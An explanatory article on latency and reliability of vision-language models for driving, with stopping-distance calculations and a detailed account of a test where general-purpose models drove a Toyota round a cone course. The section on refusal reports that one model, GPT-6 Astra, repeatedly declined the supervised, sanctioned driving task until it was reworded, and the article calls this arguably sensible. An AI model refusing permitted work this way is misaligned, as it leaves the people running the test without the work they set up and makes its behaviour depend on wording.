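# Can general-purpose vision-language models be relied on for split-second decisions in cars and mining trucks?

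## What would it mean to rely on such a model to drive?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. If someone shows it a photograph of a junction and asks who should go first, it writes an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to use them for driving, hoping that a network trained on a large part of the internet will handle scenes that engineers didn't plan for.

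Researchers work with two kinds of model, and results for one can't be assumed to apply to the other. A general-purpose model is built for many tasks and used as released, without any driving-specific training. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers had several of these models control a Toyota Corolla on a cone course. In 2024, other researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on driving scenes from mines. A driving-trained model, usually called a vision-language-action model in papers, starts as a vision-language model, which its developers then train on driving data until it outputs a path or control commands. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is one whose workings are public.

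### How a picture becomes a command

Software first cuts the image into small square patches, and a component called the vision encoder turns them into vectors, which are long rows of numbers that the language part of the model can process. In Alpamayo 1, each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, according to the analysis of its released code in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Software also splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The language part processes all the vectors together and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one token, and the model adds it to the sequence and computes new probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

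The probability of an answer with tokens t₁ to tₘ is the product of p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over every i. Much of the argument about driving follows from this process of generating one token at a time. A longer answer takes more time because every token needs its own pass through the network. The same image can produce different answers on different runs because the sampler usually chooses tokens with some randomness. No step checks the finished answer against the image. The image affects the probabilities, but so do the wording of the question and the patterns in the training text. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows.

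Other software has to convert the model's text into a command. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to RT-2, a Google robot model from 2023. Given a camera image and asked what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, RT-2 answered with a row of eight numbers, most of which set the position, angle and opening of the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the model got the same question with a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times. The model could produce usable numbers only because Google had trained it on more than 130,000 tasks that human operators had performed by remote control.

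Models trained for driving either express their actions as text or replace the text with something quicker. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general scheme as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, instructions, the car's own speed), F is the vision-language model, and H is an "action head" that converts the internal state of F into an action a. Some heads write the action as text. Others compute steering angles or waypoints directly, score a set of candidate paths and choose the best, or start from random noise and refine it into a path.

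Alpamayo 1 takes the four latest images from each of four cameras, along with the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds, and writes a short piece of reasoning. A separate decoder then starts with a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it ten times to produce a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, in 64 steps of a tenth of a second each. The decoder works from the internal record that the language part built up while processing the images and writing the reasoning, and does not receive the reasoning as text.

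NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains why standard vision-language models need to be adapted for driving. They process each image or video frame independently, which produces too many tokens for real-time use when a car has several cameras. Writing a path as text, one waypoint at a time, is also slow, and the format doesn't ensure that a car could physically follow the path.

### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

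For most of its history, self-driving software did not use language models. *Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the separate modules of the conventional driving stack, which handle perception, prediction, planning and control. To see how these modules work, suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street when a woman steps off the kerb between two parked vans, 25 metres ahead.

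The perception module marks a region of the camera image as a pedestrian, uses lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to place her at 25 metres, and compares this with earlier readings to get her speed, say 1.4 metres per second towards the lane. The prediction module calculates that the car will reach her position in a little over two seconds, by which time she will have walked about three metres and be in front of it. It also allows for the possibility that she stops at the edge. The planning module then compares holding speed, which risks hitting her, with swerving, which takes the car into the oncoming lane, and braking, which avoids both. To stop five metres short of her, the car needs a steady deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared, provided the brakes act at once. The control module converts that into brake pressure and keeps correcting it as the car slows. The cycle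 then repeats with new sensor data, so the plan changes if she steps back.

If a car with a modular driving system brakes late, an engineer can check each module in turn to find the one that failed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, but point out that each module passes on only a summary, which discards information. For example, if the perception module sends the planning module only positions and speeds, it cannot pass on the fact that a woman is looking at her phone.

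An end-to-end driving policy is one trained network that maps sensor data to a path, rather than a system built around hand-designed messages. Training adjusts the whole network together to produce the right path, which usually means one close to what a human driver did in a recording. In the kerb scene, such a network slows down because similar images in its training data went with slowing down. Many end-to-end policies contain no language model, and many keep some inner structure, such as a map of occupied space. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has. The drawback of end-to-end policies is that when the car brakes late, it can be much harder to find out why.

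### Driver, adviser or development tool

A vision-language model in the driver role produces the path or the command itself. If its answer is late, the brakes come on late.

A vision-language model used as an adviser works beside a faster system that steers continuously, an arrangement known as a fast-slow design. *DriveAction* (2025), a paper on testing driving models, places this design historically between plain end-to-end driving and today's vision-language-action models, with the language model as a separate module that made occasional suggestions. Waymo still uses a similar approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model, which Waymo has trained on its own driving data, can send a signal that prompts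 the car to turn round or take another route. A separate component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slow answer from the vision-language model may therefore mean a detour, but the car can react to the woman at the kerb without waiting for it. A wrong answer can still do harm, and Waymo has a further layer on board that checks every proposed path.

A model used only as a development tool does not run in the vehicle. Waymo builds "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car and uses them to train smaller "student" models that do. Other teachers help simulate traffic or find bad driving in the logs. A mistake at this stage ends up in a data set or a test report, where engineers have time to find it.

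In all of these cases, a company can truthfully announce that its cars "use a vision-language model", so a buyer or regulator learns very little from the announcement alone.

### Why some people want these models and others doubt them

The main attraction of using a vision-language model to drive is that it could handle rare scenes better. NVIDIA argues that networks trained to imitate human drivers do worst in unusual and dangerous situations because the recordings contain so few of them. A vision-language model can draw on knowledge from outside its driving data. A robot controlled by RT-2, for example, moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift even though its robot training data had never included her. Such a model could also help a car interpret other people's intentions. A human driver easily understands a police officer waving traffic around a crash, but this is hard to capture in rules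 because the car has to interpret the gesture and also guess what the other confused drivers will do. Advocates also value models that write down their reasons, because this gives engineers something to inspect and perhaps gives a monitoring system something to check while the car is moving.

Carmakers are already buying learned driving systems. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement to put the startup Wayve's AI Driver into future cars (Vimal, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system*). Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task. Wayve and Tesla both expect simple architectures at large scale to outperform designs with more hand-made structure.

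Waymo is the most prominent doubter, though it uses these models itself. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) praises their high-level reasoning but calls them "too slow for real-time control" and says they lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Understanding AI adds that writing out reasoning token by token makes response times long and unpredictable, and that the models can miss objects or invent them. An invented pedestrian can make a vehicle brake hard with no hazard ahead and a lorry close behind. A chatbot user who gets nonsense can ask again, but a car has no refresh button, as Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, pointed out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

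Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its head start. That is a good reason to be wary of Waymo's verdict on rivals' systems, but a weaker reason to dismiss its concern about delay, which others can measure. Academic surveys list the same problems. *Foundation models for autonomous driving* (Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues, 2026) includes weak grounding, invented details, real-time limits and verification among the open challenges. Verification may be the hardest to solve. Engineers can test a perception module on its own by checking whether it finds every pedestrian in a set of scenes. A single large network offers fewer places to run such tests, and a developer has to show that the car is safe as well as make it safe.

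### Tests on recordings and tests with consequences

An open-loop test uses recorded scenes. The model receives images from a drive that a human has already completed and proposes a path, and the tester typically measures how far that path is from the one the human took. The model's proposal doesn't change the rest of the recording. A quiz about traffic photographs is also an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the real or simulated vehicle carries out the model's decision, and the next image shows the result.

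A good open-loop score need not carry over to actual driving, for several reasons that the kerb scene illustrates. If the human driver in the recording braked for the woman, a model that brakes half a second later travels five to six metres further before it stops, which uses up the entire margin in the example above. That error barely changes an average over thousands of uneventful scenes. A model that finds a different but equally safe way past her scores lower because it didn't copy the human. A model can also score well without using the image of the woman. If its inputs include the car's recent speed and the human has already touched the brake, it can simply continue the slowdown. Guan and colleagues warn about such shortcuts.

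Errors also accumulate in a closed loop. In a recording, each new frame puts the car back where the human drove it. In a closed loop, a small steering error leaves the car slightly off its line, the next image looks a little less like the training data, and the next error tends to be larger. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, call this the snowball effect. They add that other road users in a recording cannot react to the car, and that turning a path into steering and braking introduces further errors. In their comparison, newer open-loop scores, which check a proposed path for collisions and for leaving the road, track closed-loop results better. The match is imperfect, partly because a very timid planner can score well on recordings but lose points in simulation for driving too slowly.

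Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, so they are limited by how realistically programmers have modeled pedestrians. But only a closed-loop test can show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

### What reliance requires

Relying on a model for a driving decision means having good grounds to expect that it will decide correctly before a deadline, with a known and low enough failure rate, under stated conditions. Correct decisions include not braking when there is no hazard. Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, which includes the roads, speeds and weather in which a system is meant to drive. A failure rate measured on dry suburban streets does not apply to a mine haul road at night.

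The acceptable error rate depends on how often the model has to decide. A system that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million of them were dangerously wrong, a single car would make such an error about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of a thousand cars would make 36 an hour. At the same error rate, an adviser that a car consults twice a day would make one such error in well over a thousand years. Relying on a model to drive therefore requires far stronger evidence than relying on the same model for advice.

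A late answer is a failure, just as a wrong one is. Latency is the time from the capture of an image to the command based on it. A low average latency is not enough, because some answers can still be late. If one in fifty misses the deadline, the failure rate is at least one in fifty, even if every answer is sensible. Whichever model is used, the deadline depends on the car's speed, the grip of its tyres and the distance to the hazard, for example a pedestrian at the kerb.

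## How much time does an emergency leave, and how long do the models take?

A car that has to stop covers ground in two stages. Until the brakes bite it keeps its speed v, so a delay of t seconds uses up v·t metres. After that it slows at a steady rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The whole stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 m/s. Hard braking on a dry road gives a deceleration of about 7 m/s², so the second term is about 14 metres. Faster software can shorten only the first term.

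By the same formula, the brakes must take effect within D/v − v/(2a) seconds for the car to stop before a hazard D metres away. If the woman from the kerb scene steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, this deadline is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 seconds. At 30 km/h it is 2.4 seconds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the deadline at 50 km/h falls to 0.06 seconds, and practically nothing could stop the car in time.

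Missing the deadline by a little is much better than missing it by a lot. On the dry road, the car hits her at 22 km/h if the brakes take effect after 1 second, and at the full 50 km/h if they take effect after 1.8 seconds or more.

### Human drivers and automatic brakes

Human drivers often miss this deadline too. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Marc Green, 2000) reviewed studies of how long drivers take to detect a hazard and move a foot to the brake. Drivers who knew when and where the signal would come took 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. They took about 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moved into their path. A surprised driver at 50 km/h therefore covers 21 metres before braking and hits the woman at about 42 km/h. A driver who sees the parked vans and expects someone to step out brakes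 much sooner, and will probably have slowed down already.

Many new cars also have automatic emergency braking, which needs no language model. The system divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time falls below a threshold. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in passenger cars, requires them to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². To stop from 50 km/h at that rate, the car must start slowing when the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. Designers don't want the system to brake much earlier than necessary, because many situations that look dangerous three seconds ahead resolve themselves, and braking for them would be a false alarm.

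Automatic emergency brakes react quickly, but that alone doesn't make them reliable. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Jessica Cicchino (2022) found that brakes with pedestrian detection were associated with a 25 to 27% lower risk of hitting a pedestrian, but found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting. Even so, a vision-language model that makes emergency decisions should be compared with a human driver who has automatic brakes, not a human alone.

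### The models' delays in metres

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports the shortest delay for a reasoning model on a car's own computer, 160 to 190 milliseconds for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model trained for driving. ReCogDrive, another driving-trained model, had a delay of 0.8 seconds on a vehicle. The general-purpose models in the Toyota test, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran and Mahns, 2026), had delays of 4.9 and 22.2 seconds, and the car kept moving while a model worked out its next command.

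| Delay | Who or what | Distance before braking at 50 km/h | Total stopping distance | Person 25 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16–0.19 s | Alpamayo 2 Edge, according to NVIDIA | 2.2–2.6 m | about 16 m | Car stops about 9 m short |
| 0.8 s | ReCogDrive | 11 m | 25 m | Car barely stops |
| 1.5 s | Surprised human driver | 21 m | 35 m | Impact at about 42 km/h |
| 4.9 s | General-purpose model, shorter delay | 68 m | 82 m | Impact at 50 km/h |
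| 22.2 s | General-purpose model, longer delay | 308 m | 322 m | Impact at 50 km/h |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the Toyota moved slowly around a car park. The table also understates the machines' stopping distances because it assumes that their brakes take effect immediately, whereas the human figure already includes the time to move a foot to the pedal. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, every machine travels 2.8 metres further before stopping, and the car with the 0.8-second delay hits the woman at 22 km/h.

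### Where the time goes

For a model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path, latency is roughly

L = E + P + n·c + A + N

where E is the time to encode the images, P the time to read the prompt, n the number of tokens the model writes, c the time per token, A the time to compute the path and N the network delay. The t in the stopping formula is longer than L. It also includes the wait for the next image and the time the brakes take to act.

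*AUGUstus* (2026) gives measurements of several of these terms for a driving-trained model on an H800, a data-centre chip. Encoding the images took 40 milliseconds. Reading a prompt of more than 2,000 tokens took 46 milliseconds, even before the developers optimised that step, because the network processes the whole prompt in one pass. Writing was much slower, at 27 milliseconds per token, so an optional explanation of 166 tokens took about 4.5 seconds. The developers switch the explanation off when speed matters, and the model then produces its action in under 100 milliseconds.

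Generating text is slow because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so a chip that reads 250 gigabytes per second would need at least 80 milliseconds per token. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the minimum would be 16 milliseconds. Developers who want to run a model in a car therefore start by making it smaller.

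*Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates the time needed to generate each reasoning token from the time needed to generate the path that follows. The path takes about the same time regardless of the length of the reasoning, but the reasoning time, n·c in the formula, doubles when the number of tokens doubles. While the model generates each token, the car moves v·c metres closer to the hazard. At 27 milliseconds per token and 50 km/h, that is 38 centimetres, so a car that waited for all 166 tokens would travel 62 metres.

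In the 25-metre example, the deadline is 0.8 seconds. The brakes take 0.2 seconds, and encoding, reading and computing the path take another 0.1, which leaves half a second to generate about 18 tokens, or one short sentence. Models that reason at length far exceed this limit. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists a latency of 1.07 seconds for the driving-trained model AutoVLA in its fast mode and 10.5 seconds in its slow mode.

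A published latency may leave out part of the delay between a pedestrian appearing and the car braking. *SV-WAM* (2026), on a driving model that can also predict future video, counts the time from preprocessed inputs to the finished path, which excludes the time the camera and brakes take. The paper also shows that images from many cameras can be slow to process. Encoding six views took about 175 milliseconds on an H20 chip. On the faster H800, the model produces about two paths per second. If a pedestrian appears just after the camera has taken an image, up to half a second passes before the next computation starts, and computing the path may take another half second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that second.

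### Is latency just an engineering problem?

For driving-trained models, I think the evidence mostly supports the objection that engineers are good at making slow software fast.

 

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the latency of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving-trained model with 10 billion parameters, from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a single chip by reducing four kinds of wasted computation. The model had re-encoded overlapping video frames, recomputed context it could have kept from the previous moment, and generated highly predictable reasoning one token at a time. It had also spent equal effort on every step of refining a random sequence into a path, although some steps need less. The changes barely affected how far the model's paths lay from the recorded ones, which is an open-loop measure.

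That result came from an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. NVIDIA describes its earlier Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud and that developers can use to train smaller models for the vehicle. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which the company presented in November 2026, is meant for the vehicle and runs on the DRIVE AGX Thor car computer.

Several changes make it quick. It has only 2 billion parameters, which reduces c. It also skips the written reasoning during routine driving, so n is often zero. When it does reason, it uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first rejection. If the main model accepts each proposal with probability α, then k proposals yield on average 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ tokens per pass. With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, that makes 3.4 tokens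 in roughly the time of one. NVIDIA's TensorRT software then adapts the network to the chip.

The range of 160 to 190 milliseconds is NVIDIA's own figure, and the post gives it in an AI-generated summary. An independent measurement would be useful, since NVIDIA sells the computer and offers the model. The figure covers the time from camera image to planned path, but not the time the brakes take. Because the model reasons only some of the time, it is fastest in routine traffic and slowest in unusual scenes where it has to write out its reasoning, and some of those scenes are emergencies. Buyers should therefore ask for the slowest response times in such scenes as well as the typical range.

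### A small model that learns from a large one

Distillation, the kind of teacher-and-student training that Waymo uses, is another way to save time. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving-trained model SimLingo as the teacher. Training penalises the student when its path differs from the correct one or from the teacher's, or when its internal representations of the image and the driving situation differ from the teacher's. A second stage freezes the driving part and trains a separate language part to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

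Huang and colleagues tested the student on 220 simulated routes, scoring how much of each route the car completed, with penalties for infractions. Imitating a teacher raised the small network's score from 34 to 85, level with SimLingo. On an A100 data-centre chip, the time per image fell from 1,544 milliseconds to 196 milliseconds with language and 34 milliseconds without it.

The paper's headline speed-up of 44.8 times compares the teacher with language to the student without it. A version of SimLingo without language took only 41 milliseconds and scored slightly higher than the student, so most of the saving comes from leaving out the language. The student's language part has no role in steering. Engineers can run it on logged images after a crash to get a description of what went wrong, but the car doesn't reason in words before it brakes. RT-VLA is good evidence that a small network can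 drive as well as a large one in simulation, but it doesn't show that a model has time to reason in words during an emergency.

Comparing latencies between papers also takes some care, because latency depends on the chip, the software and the amount of text as well as on the model. *AutoMoT* gives SimLingo's latency as 430 milliseconds, less than a third of the figure in *RT-VLA*. *AutoMoT* also reports 37 milliseconds for its own model in a fast-slow design, where reasoning and action run at separate rates, and 117 when they run together. The shorter figure measures how soon a new action appears, but the reasoning behind that action may be older.

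### What a few tenths of a second can do

Even a delay of 0.2 seconds may still cause problems, as *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests. The researchers simulated a car that asks a remote human operator questions such as whether it is safe to merge. They used no language model and set the delays themselves, but any decision-maker that works from an old image faces the same basic difficulty. The right answer to "Is it safe to pass the parked truck now?" may change from "pass" to "hold" before the reply arrives.

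The simulated operator estimated the probability of a collision and told the car to brake when it exceeded 0.3. In the merging scene, the operator registered the first sign of risk 0.12 seconds late with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 0.48 seconds late with 400. Delays had a larger effect in turns because the risk changed abruptly. In a left turn, the operator's estimate crossed the braking threshold 0.71 seconds late with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 1.58 seconds late with 150. With delays above 200 milliseconds, it didn't cross the threshold before the impact.

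Xie and colleagues then tried to compensate by showing the operator where the other vehicle would probably be when the answer took effect. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, this cut the collision rate from 100% to 16% in the merging scene and from 81% to 9% in right turns. It helped much less at 400 milliseconds, when 66% of the merges and 73% of the right turns still ended in a collision. The researchers chose scenes with a conflict in them, so these percentages don't measure crash rates in ordinary traffic. A model trained for driving may also predict movement better than the simulated operator did.

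### What the faster models leave open about hosted ones

None of these methods shows that a general-purpose model on a company's servers can meet the deadline. *FlashDrive* changes how the network runs, and *RT-VLA* trains a student model on its teacher's internal representations. A carmaker that sends images to a hosted model and gets text back can't do either. The company that runs the model could, but a small, fast version might lose some of the broad knowledge that made the large one attractive for rare scenes. *RT-VLA* doesn't test this, since its teacher was already a driving model and its routes covered a limited set of simulated situations.

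The models in the Toyota test might answer faster at a lower setting, however, though they might also drive worse. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler list all four at "medium" on the *DrivingBench* leaderboard. To meet the 0.8-second deadline, the shorter of the two delays would have to fall to less than a sixth of its current length, even without counting the time the brakes need.

Running the model in the cloud also adds a network delay, N, which a model inside the car avoids. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* that the models ran in the cloud and connected to the Toyota through a phone hotspot. A better connection would shorten the typical delay, but a mobile signal can still drop out just as someone steps off the kerb, so the car needs an onboard system that can brake without waiting for a reply.

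## What happened when general-purpose models drove a real car?

In *DrivingBench*, four general-purpose models controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla. Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler, colleagues at an AI mathematics startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, published it in September 2026. According to *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026), they wanted to know whether models that had probably never been trained to drive could do it at all, not to show that plugging ChatGPT into a car is practical.

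### Three tools and a foot over the brake

The team fitted the Corolla with a comma four, a small computer with cameras that car owners can buy and mount on the windscreen to add driver assistance. They changed its software, openpilot, so that it took orders from a model. Each model ran inside an agent application, a program that lets a model call tools as well as write text, and had three tools for the car:

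- `observe` returned a narrow and a wide camera image, along with the car's speed and steering angle.
- `set_motion` took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s (about 2 to 13 km/h) and a duration from 5 to 60 seconds.
- `stop_now` braked immediately.

The car kept moving under each motion command until a new one replaced it, but braked if the command's duration ran out first. The models also had to give a short reason with each command. These reasons had no effect on the car but helped the team work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

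Cones marked a 127-metre course through an empty car park. The course had one left turn and two right turns, and the car had to park in a 7-by-5-metre zone at the end. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and stopped the car when it left the course or was about to hit a kerb.

Ramabadran and Mahns define progress as the furthest point along the centre of the 127-metre course that the car reached while within 4 metres of it, as a share of the course's length. One result depends on this generous margin. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt scored 49%, but the car had swung up to 5.4 metres wide and then recovered. With a 3-metre margin, it would have scored 17%.

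Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could refer to everything it had seen and written in earlier attempts. After a failure, the operator asked the model why the attempt had ended and what it could do better, then drove the car back to the same marked spot for the next attempt.

### One finish in eleven attempts

| Model and application | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time to a command | Share of time the car was moving |
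|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s | 65–85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s | 15–45% |
| Grok 4.6, Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s | 35–53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s | 36–46% |

Astra reached the finishing zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, an average of 1.6 km/h. A person would need well under a minute. The Ramabadran and Mahns leaderboard lists $7.74 in model fees for that run, or about six cents a metre. No other attempt got halfway, and eight of the eleven ended at the first turn, within about 15 metres of the start. The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking, and there were no collisions.

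Response speed doesn't explain the ranking. Sol ran in the same application as Astra and took only half a second longer to issue a command, but it never got past the first turn. Fable was by far the slowest of the four, yet it came second. A faster connection or chip would therefore not have been enough to get the other models round the course.

The times in the table start at the model's previous tool call, not when the camera took the picture, so the delay from image to command could be longer. Grok sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its most recent image, and the car had rolled 7.4 metres by then. One of Fable's commands relied on an image 55 seconds old, although the car had moved only 2.1 metres since that image.

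Fable's car moved so little because its commands kept running out. Across all four models, only 5 of the 53 follow-up commands arrived while the previous one was still running. In the other 48 cases the car had already started braking, and often it had stopped. The test was more forgiving than it sounds, because stopping for a late command in an empty car park mostly loses time, while the same stop on a busy road could cause a crash.

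Stopping also made the corners harder. The Corolla's steering motor turned the wheel only once the car was rolling, so most of a steering change took about 4 seconds from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

### Astra's first attempt

Astra's failed first attempt shows how these delays add up. The car got round the first turn and along the main aisle. Astra then treated the car as lined up with the lane, straightened the wheel and set a target speed of 1.5 m/s, but the course was about to turn right into the next aisle. When Astra detected the left-hand cones and the kerb getting closer, it ordered full right steering and a lower speed. The car still drifted over the cones towards a traffic island, and the safety driver braked.

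At 1.5 m/s, the car travels 7.4 metres during Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds and almost 3 metres more while the wheel turns, so it covers about 10 metres before it is properly turning. The tightest circle it can usually manage has a radius of 16 metres, so a right-angle turn needs another 16 metres ahead. Even the right correction therefore can't work if it starts when the kerb is already close.

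In its reflection, Astra wrote that it had declared the car aligned too early and that the car had travelled several metres during several seconds of thinking. It proposed driving at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends and islands. On the second attempt, it kept to those speeds throughout, called `observe` 33 times instead of 13, and finished. At 0.65 m/s, the car travels 4.4 metres instead of 10 while the model thinks and the wheel turns.

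Astra did learn something useful, which was to drive at less than walking pace, but that isn't a general solution to latency. A car on a residential street can slow down when the driver expects trouble, but it can't crawl everywhere in case somebody steps off the kerb.

### Misread cones

In the most common failure, which occurred in eight attempts, the model misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. The cones marked one edge of the lane at the start of the course, and both edges were visible across the images. The mistake had little to do with delay, and a faster model that made it would still have crossed the line.

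Sol interpreted green cones as marking the left edge and red cones the right, although the colours were mixed and meant nothing. On its first attempt, Grok drove straight into a gap between cones and afterwards wrote that the car was wider than it looked on camera. The team had warned every model about this in the opening prompt.

### Accurate reflections, same mistakes

Ramabadran and Mahns found that the models' explanations of their own failures were largely accurate, but this accuracy made almost no difference to how two of the four models drove.

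Sol's analysis after its second attempt correctly identified reliance on cone colour as the decisive error. Its stated plan at the start of the third was to ignore colour and follow the continuous line of cones as its left boundary. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and left the course at the same place as before.

For its third attempt, Grok planned "short overlapping moves", replacing each command several seconds before it expired. But every follow-up command again arrived after the previous one had expired. Grok typically left 18 seconds between commands in that attempt, which was too long for short moves to overlap. Each move would have had to last more than 18 seconds, and at 1 m/s the car would have covered at least 18 metres on a single command.

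Fable's case is less clear-cut. After its second attempt, it recognised that it had mistaken the diagonal line for the wrong edge of the lane, and on its third it steered correctly round the first turn and down the long aisle. It had also noted that full steering turned the car much more than it expected, and planned to use 30% as its default. At the next right turn, it ordered 30% steering at 1.2 m/s, based on an image that was 20 seconds old, and the car ran out of room. The 30% default may have contributed, as may the prompt, in which the team told the models that a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 m/s would take about 60 seconds. The measured turning circle implies about 25 seconds.

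Researchers had already seen language models describe the right action in a game and then fail to take it. In a car, this gap matters for how a company handles incidents. An engineer who asks the model why it left the lane may get a correct answer and a sensible plan, but neither is a reason to expect better driving, and only another drive can show whether the model has improved.

### A driver that may decline to drive

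Before the reported trial, Astra often refused to drive, while Sol, given identical prompts and tools, drove consistently. Astra would say it was ready and then decline when the operator told it to start. In one conversation it called its earlier refusal a mistake and then refused again. Telling it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake didn't help. It drove only after the team reframed the task, and from then on every model drove on every attempt.

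Whether Astra drove depended on the wording of the task, even though the car, the car park and the safety driver stayed the same. If it had refused every time, it would have been useless as a driver but predictable. Refusing is arguably a good decision for a chatbot that nobody has trained or approved to steer a real car. Ramabadran and Mahns leave open how such models should behave when given control of a vehicle.

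That is a reliability problem even if the model drives well whenever it doesn't refuse. Engineers often reword an instruction, add a line to a status message or update the application that passes messages along. These changes don't affect whether a conventional emergency brake works, but with a model like Astra, any of them might leave the car without a driver. A failure rate measured with one wording may not hold for another, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after each change.

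A refusal before the car sets off is only a nuisance, but if a model refuses halfway through a junction, the car carries out its last command and then stops wherever it is. No model refused mid-drive in the reported attempts, but eleven slow drives round a car park are little evidence of whether one might do so in a real emergency, when the images and messages are unlike anything in the tests.

Refusals are also a poor safeguard against dangerous requests, because a change of wording can get the model to comply. Ramabadran and Mahns point to RoboHarm, a test with robot arms, in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions, although the same model refused to drive slowly round an empty car park.

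### How far the result reaches

Each model had only one independent trial, because the attempts within a chat build on each other. Astra may have been lucky, since even a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing within three attempts would sometimes do so, and Fable may have been unlucky. The models also ran in different applications, each with its own instructions and delays, so only the comparison between Astra and Sol, which both ran in Codex, comes close to comparing the models alone.

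The car's controls contributed to some of the failures. A 100% steering command usually turned the wheel by about 130 degrees, far less than a human driver can turn it by hand, which made late corrections impossible. The speed control also overshot when the car pulled away. On its third attempt, Sol commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s.

The choice of controls also matters. In earlier versions, the models had to submit a path, for example as a series of points measured in metres, but they were bad at judging absolute distances from an image. In one development run, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a good turn because the car was no longer where the path began. Steering percentages worked better because `observe` reported the actual steering on the same scale, so a model could compare its command with the result. The team made these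 changes one after another without controlled comparisons, so nobody knows how much each helped. Better controls might raise the scores further.

*DrivingBench* doesn't measure how a model would react to a pedestrian at the kerb, because the course had no traffic, pedestrians or emergencies and the car never reached 3 m/s. The results still give some reason for pessimism, since stationary cones are easier to avoid than a moving person. The first attempt is also what matters on a street, and none of the four models got halfway round the course on its first attempt.

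As of late September 2026, the leaderboard lists only these four models, and newer ones may do better. The team plans to run several independent trials per model and vary the reasoning effort, which would show whether Astra can finish regularly and whether less reasoning improves or worsens driving.

### Closed-loop tests in simulators

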